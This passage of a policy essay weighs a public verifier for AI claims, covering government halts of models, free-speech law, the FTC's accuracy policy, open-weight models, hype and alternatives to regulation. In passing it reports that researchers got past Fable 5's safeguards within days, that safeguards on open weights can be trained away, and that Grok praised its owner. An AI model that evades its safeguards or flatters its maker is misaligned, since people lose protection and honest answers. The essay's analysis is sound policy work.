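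Companies' influence over the rules is harder to deal with. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* examines the executive order of June 2026, under which developers and the government together choose "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early. The order doesn't limit how long the early access can last. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, and secret or missing criteria favour companies that already know the officials. The order calls for agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. One law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

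Just Security also notes that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. This fits equally well with the theory that large companies want barriers against competitors and with the executive's stated reason, that no single lab should make such decisions alone. OpenAI's motives would matter less if outsiders could read the rules and see whether they favoured the company.

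A verifier will also struggle to hire people with no ties to the industry. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Published criteria, a public comment period and the same test for every company would help smaller firms, but the companies with the most money at stake will still send the most people to the meetings where officials write the rules.

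### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

In American law, a prior restraint is a government action that stops speech before it happens, and judges distrust it more than punishment afterwards. If releasing a model is speech, a halt order is a prior restraint and may be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether this argument would succeed. Mark and Scher both belong to organisations that work on the dangers of AI, and they want restrictions that would survive in court.

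An order that classified AI research and banned its publication would be a classic prior restraint, which forbids publication outright. To justify one, the government must show that publishing would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but gave up the case after a newspaper published similar material.

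The other kind is a licensing system, which courts accept more readily if it has certain safeguards. Mark and Scher place most restrictions on releasing models here. Their four safeguards show how much the design of a halting power matters:

| Safeguard | The June order on Fable 5 | The FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The letter gave no reason for the restrictions | An "imminent catastrophic risk", with thresholds for casualties and damage |
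| A prompt decision | No deadline; it lasted 18 days | Provisional orders lapse after at most 45 days |
| Court review | A customer sued, but access returned before any ruling | On constitutional grounds only, until the order becomes final |
| Burden of proof on the government | Anthropic had to apply for a licence | On the government, if the developer asks for a hearing |

All this matters only if the First Amendment covers AI models, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on that. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read, but probably does protect a model's answers as the user's speech. On this view, a government could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could restrict a paper explaining how to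 train them.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) take a broader view of what is protected, arguing that developers express themselves when they choose what a model learns and how it should behave, just as a social media company does when it chooses which posts to show. The Supreme Court accepted that argument for social media in 2024. If it did the same for AI, the government would find it very hard to defend an order aimed at what a model says, but would have a better chance of defending one aimed at what a model does, such as breaking into networks.

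A company's description of its model is speech, but the government may punish misleading advertising. A researcher who describes the same model and sells nothing has much stronger protection, even if she is wrong. The government would not restrict her speech by testing her claim and publishing the result.

A government can publish its own opinion, but it may not use that opinion as a threat. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The lists had no legal force, but the commission reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this was censorship. By the same reasoning, a verifier may announce that a model failed a test, but an official may not hint that a company will lose its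 contracts unless it stops talking about the result. The risk of such threats is smaller if the verifier has no power over contracts or releases.

Advertising rules also need care, because the US government can make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, but a disputed test result may not qualify. A verifier could probably require any advertisement that cites its finding to quote its full summary, because a selective quotation would mislead. Making a company advertise a finding it disputes would be much riskier legally. Laws outside the United States often allow more regulation of speech. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, allows necessary and proportionate limits on expression for public safety.

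### Could a verifier become a ministry of truth?

Critics also fear that a government able to declare claims false will soon use that power against its opponents' opinions. The FTC gave them an example in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

The FTC's statement argues that AI companies have promised customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output. It concludes that a company is probably deceiving people if it steers its model towards an ideological goal without a prominent disclaimer. The FTC's examples include training a model to correct "historical injustices" and putting "equity" ahead of accuracy. The statement, which a presidential order required the FTC to write, also argues that federal law overrides state laws that would make AI companies deceive their customers.

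Groups that often disagree with each other opposed the FTC's policy. Public Knowledge and its partners ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, which also promise accuracy and have political leanings. They point out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although the World Health Organization's experts reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and found no link. A later administration could use the same power to penalise the opposite views. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but says the agency would itself become an "arbiter of truth".

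The groups led by Public Knowledge expect the FTC to enforce its policy unequally. They list several times in 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced strange political material or praised Musk extravagantly, and say that the FTC never investigated. Anthropic, meanwhile, faced bans. The contrast suggests unequal treatment, but other agencies imposed those bans, and the FTC's policy was still a proposal.

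Both sets of critics accept the kind of checking that a public verifier would mostly do. The Cato Institute contrasts vague slogans with the older FTC cases, which concerned "specific, measurable" promises. Public Knowledge and its partners approve of the case against Workado over its program for detecting AI-written text. A tester can count how often such a program is right, but can't do the same for a chatbot's answers about historical injustice, because people disagree about which answers are right.

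A government tester has already crossed this boundary. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, it counted how often the models repeated "misleading" Chinese government narratives, so its staff had to decide which narratives were misleading. Many readers will agree with their choices, but a Chinese agency could use the same method on American models and reach the opposite conclusion. A law creating a verifier should therefore limit it to testing what AI systems can do and how often they succeed, and exclude contested political questions.

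### Delay, and the models that no order can reach

When a government halts a model, patients, programmers and network defenders lose the use of it. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the discoveries that scientists would have made with the model. Rules on accuracy could also slow improvements. The Cato Institute notes that after Fable 5 returned, its new safeguards sent some questions to a weaker model, which the FTC's proposed policy might have treated as deceiving users.

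A waiting period before release delays a product, but testing a public claim does not if the product stays on sale during the test. The White House first planned to take 90 days with each powerful new model and cut this to 30 after companies objected. Leading companies release a model about every two months, so under the 90-day plan many models would have been out of date before the public could use them. A 30-day wait is less disruptive, but it comes before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't specify when everyone else gets access.

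A more serious objection is that these powers would not reach every model. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest closed models from American companies. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that had led officials to halt Fable 5. The US government could forbid American companies to host such a model, and the EU could restrict its sale, but neither could delete the copies on people's computers. Anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards away.

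So a halt on a closed model can usually only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. If open models were six months behind, the ability would reach everyone about six months later than otherwise. That delay can still be useful. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos to repair flaws, and every extra month let them repair more. But the benefit depends on somebody using the time, and it disappears if an equally capable open model is already available.

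A government's limited reach is less of a problem for testing, since a verifier can download an open model. Hospitals and banks can use the results to learn what capabilities attackers will soon have. No government can take the model back, so if it is dangerous, the only remaining response is better defence.

If only American companies face halts, some of their users will switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. An agreement between governments would help, but no existing one covers halts, and no country can easily verify what another country's companies run on their own servers.

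### False comfort and louder alarms

People can become careless once a model has passed a test. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch, yet Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within days. Amazon's method was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, so the testers had not been wrong, but a customer who had heard only that the government had tested the model could easily have expected more protection.

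Tech Policy Press makes the related complaint that if the government examines a model and can't or won't act on what it finds, the public gets the impression of oversight without the protection. The reply is that people already rely on assurances, mostly from the companies themselves, and an independent test with stated limits is better. False reassurance becomes more dangerous when passing a test has legal effects, as in Connecticut, where a company that is sued can use a pass in its defence. Legislators could remove this danger by making a pass count only as evidence about the version and the risks tested.

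An official warning about AI can also do harm by distracting people from its present problems. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril writes that tobacco companies asked for more research into known harms, whereas AI companies offer politicians imagined ones. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' language about extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

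The sequence of events doesn't show that one caused the other, and Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence that companies planned it. But a government that confirms a frightening claim will make it more prominent. Investors may then put more money into the company, and rival governments may decide they need the same ability.

This fear has some historical support. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld research on nuclear fission, including the finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If an American agency had announced that graphite worked, it would have helped them without revealing anything about how to build a bomb. A verifier that confirms an AI ability likewise tells rivals that their own attempts are worth the money.

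False alarms can drive races too. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers. The United States still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. A verifier could likewise remove one bad reason for an AI race without stopping the race. When a claim is true and rivals don't yet know it, the verifier may do better to brief defenders privately before disclosing it publicly.

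### When the government is the one exaggerating

Officials themselves make dramatic claims about AI. In May 2025 von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, decades earlier than people had once thought. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that more than 200 scientists and scholars have signed a letter asking her to retract her claims. The signatories warned that technology executives' predictions were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives". Shrishak and Birhane, who both support the letter, also criticise a German minister for saying, without evidence, that machines had surpassed human intelligence.

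Supporters of these powers argue that dramatic claims about AI shape spending. A European Commission plan for AI says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The Commission had other reasons for wanting data centres, so it is hard to say how much of the plan depends on the prediction.

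Von der Leyen's forecast looks more plausible now than when the scientists objected to it. During 2026, AI models solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though they still fell short of professional standards in much everyday research work. The term "human reasoning" is too vague to determine whether she was right. In 2025, a careful verifier would have called her claim unsupported, since her only evidence was other people's predictions, but would have had no basis for calling it false.

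A verifier that answers to ministers is unlikely to publish a finding against one of them. The UK Statistics Authority, which does similar work for statistics, reports to Parliament, and its chair can publicly correct a minister. In September 2017 the chair wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, to object to his repeated claim that leaving the EU would free up £350 million a week. The letter became national news, but Johnson disputed it and kept his job.

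An AI verifier with the same independence could have asked the Pentagon for evidence of Anthropic's supposed back door into Claude, and told the public if it received none. Claims based on secret evidence would still be difficult to verify, because the agency making the claim also controls who may see the evidence. Legislators with security clearances could examine it, or the government could let independent specialists study it and speak publicly. Outsiders also need enough of the verifier's data to check its work by repeating its tests.

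### Could something else do the job?

A government isn't the only institution that can expose a false claim.

| Alternative | Main strength | Main weakness for dramatic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm, and lawsuits force them to hand over records | Somebody usually has to suffer a loss first, and cases take years |
| Private testing | Skilled and quick, with no minister to please | Companies decide who gets access |
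| Journalism | Can expose what companies and officials both want to hide | Reporters can seldom test an unreleased model |
| Prediction markets | Reward people for being right and respond to news within minutes | Need a precise question and somebody trusted to decide the answer |

Liability may be the best protection against political abuse, because injured people choose whom to sue and a judge decides. Lawsuits can also test claims, as when the government gave up its story about the back door after Anthropic sued. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to discourage the worst disasters. It also does almost nothing about false claims that cost nobody any money.

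Private testers and journalists have already done much of the useful checking. Epoch AI separated the stronger parts of Anthropic's claims about Mythos from the weaker ones, and Bloomberg obtained the letter that halted Fable 5. Both relied on material that companies had released or somebody was willing to leak. They could have done little to check December's cryptography claim.

A prediction market could put a probability on that claim, and a sudden change in price might be a sign that insiders knew something. Insiders could also profit at the expense of everyone else. If only a few people traded, one rich and confident bettor could move the price. Somebody would also have to decide whether the claim was true, and only the companies and governments involved could do that while the evidence stayed secret.

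The Cato Institute prefers education to regulation, since a public that understands AI can judge vague promises for itself. Such education would help people choose between chatbots, but it would not help a bank decide whether its encryption is still safe.
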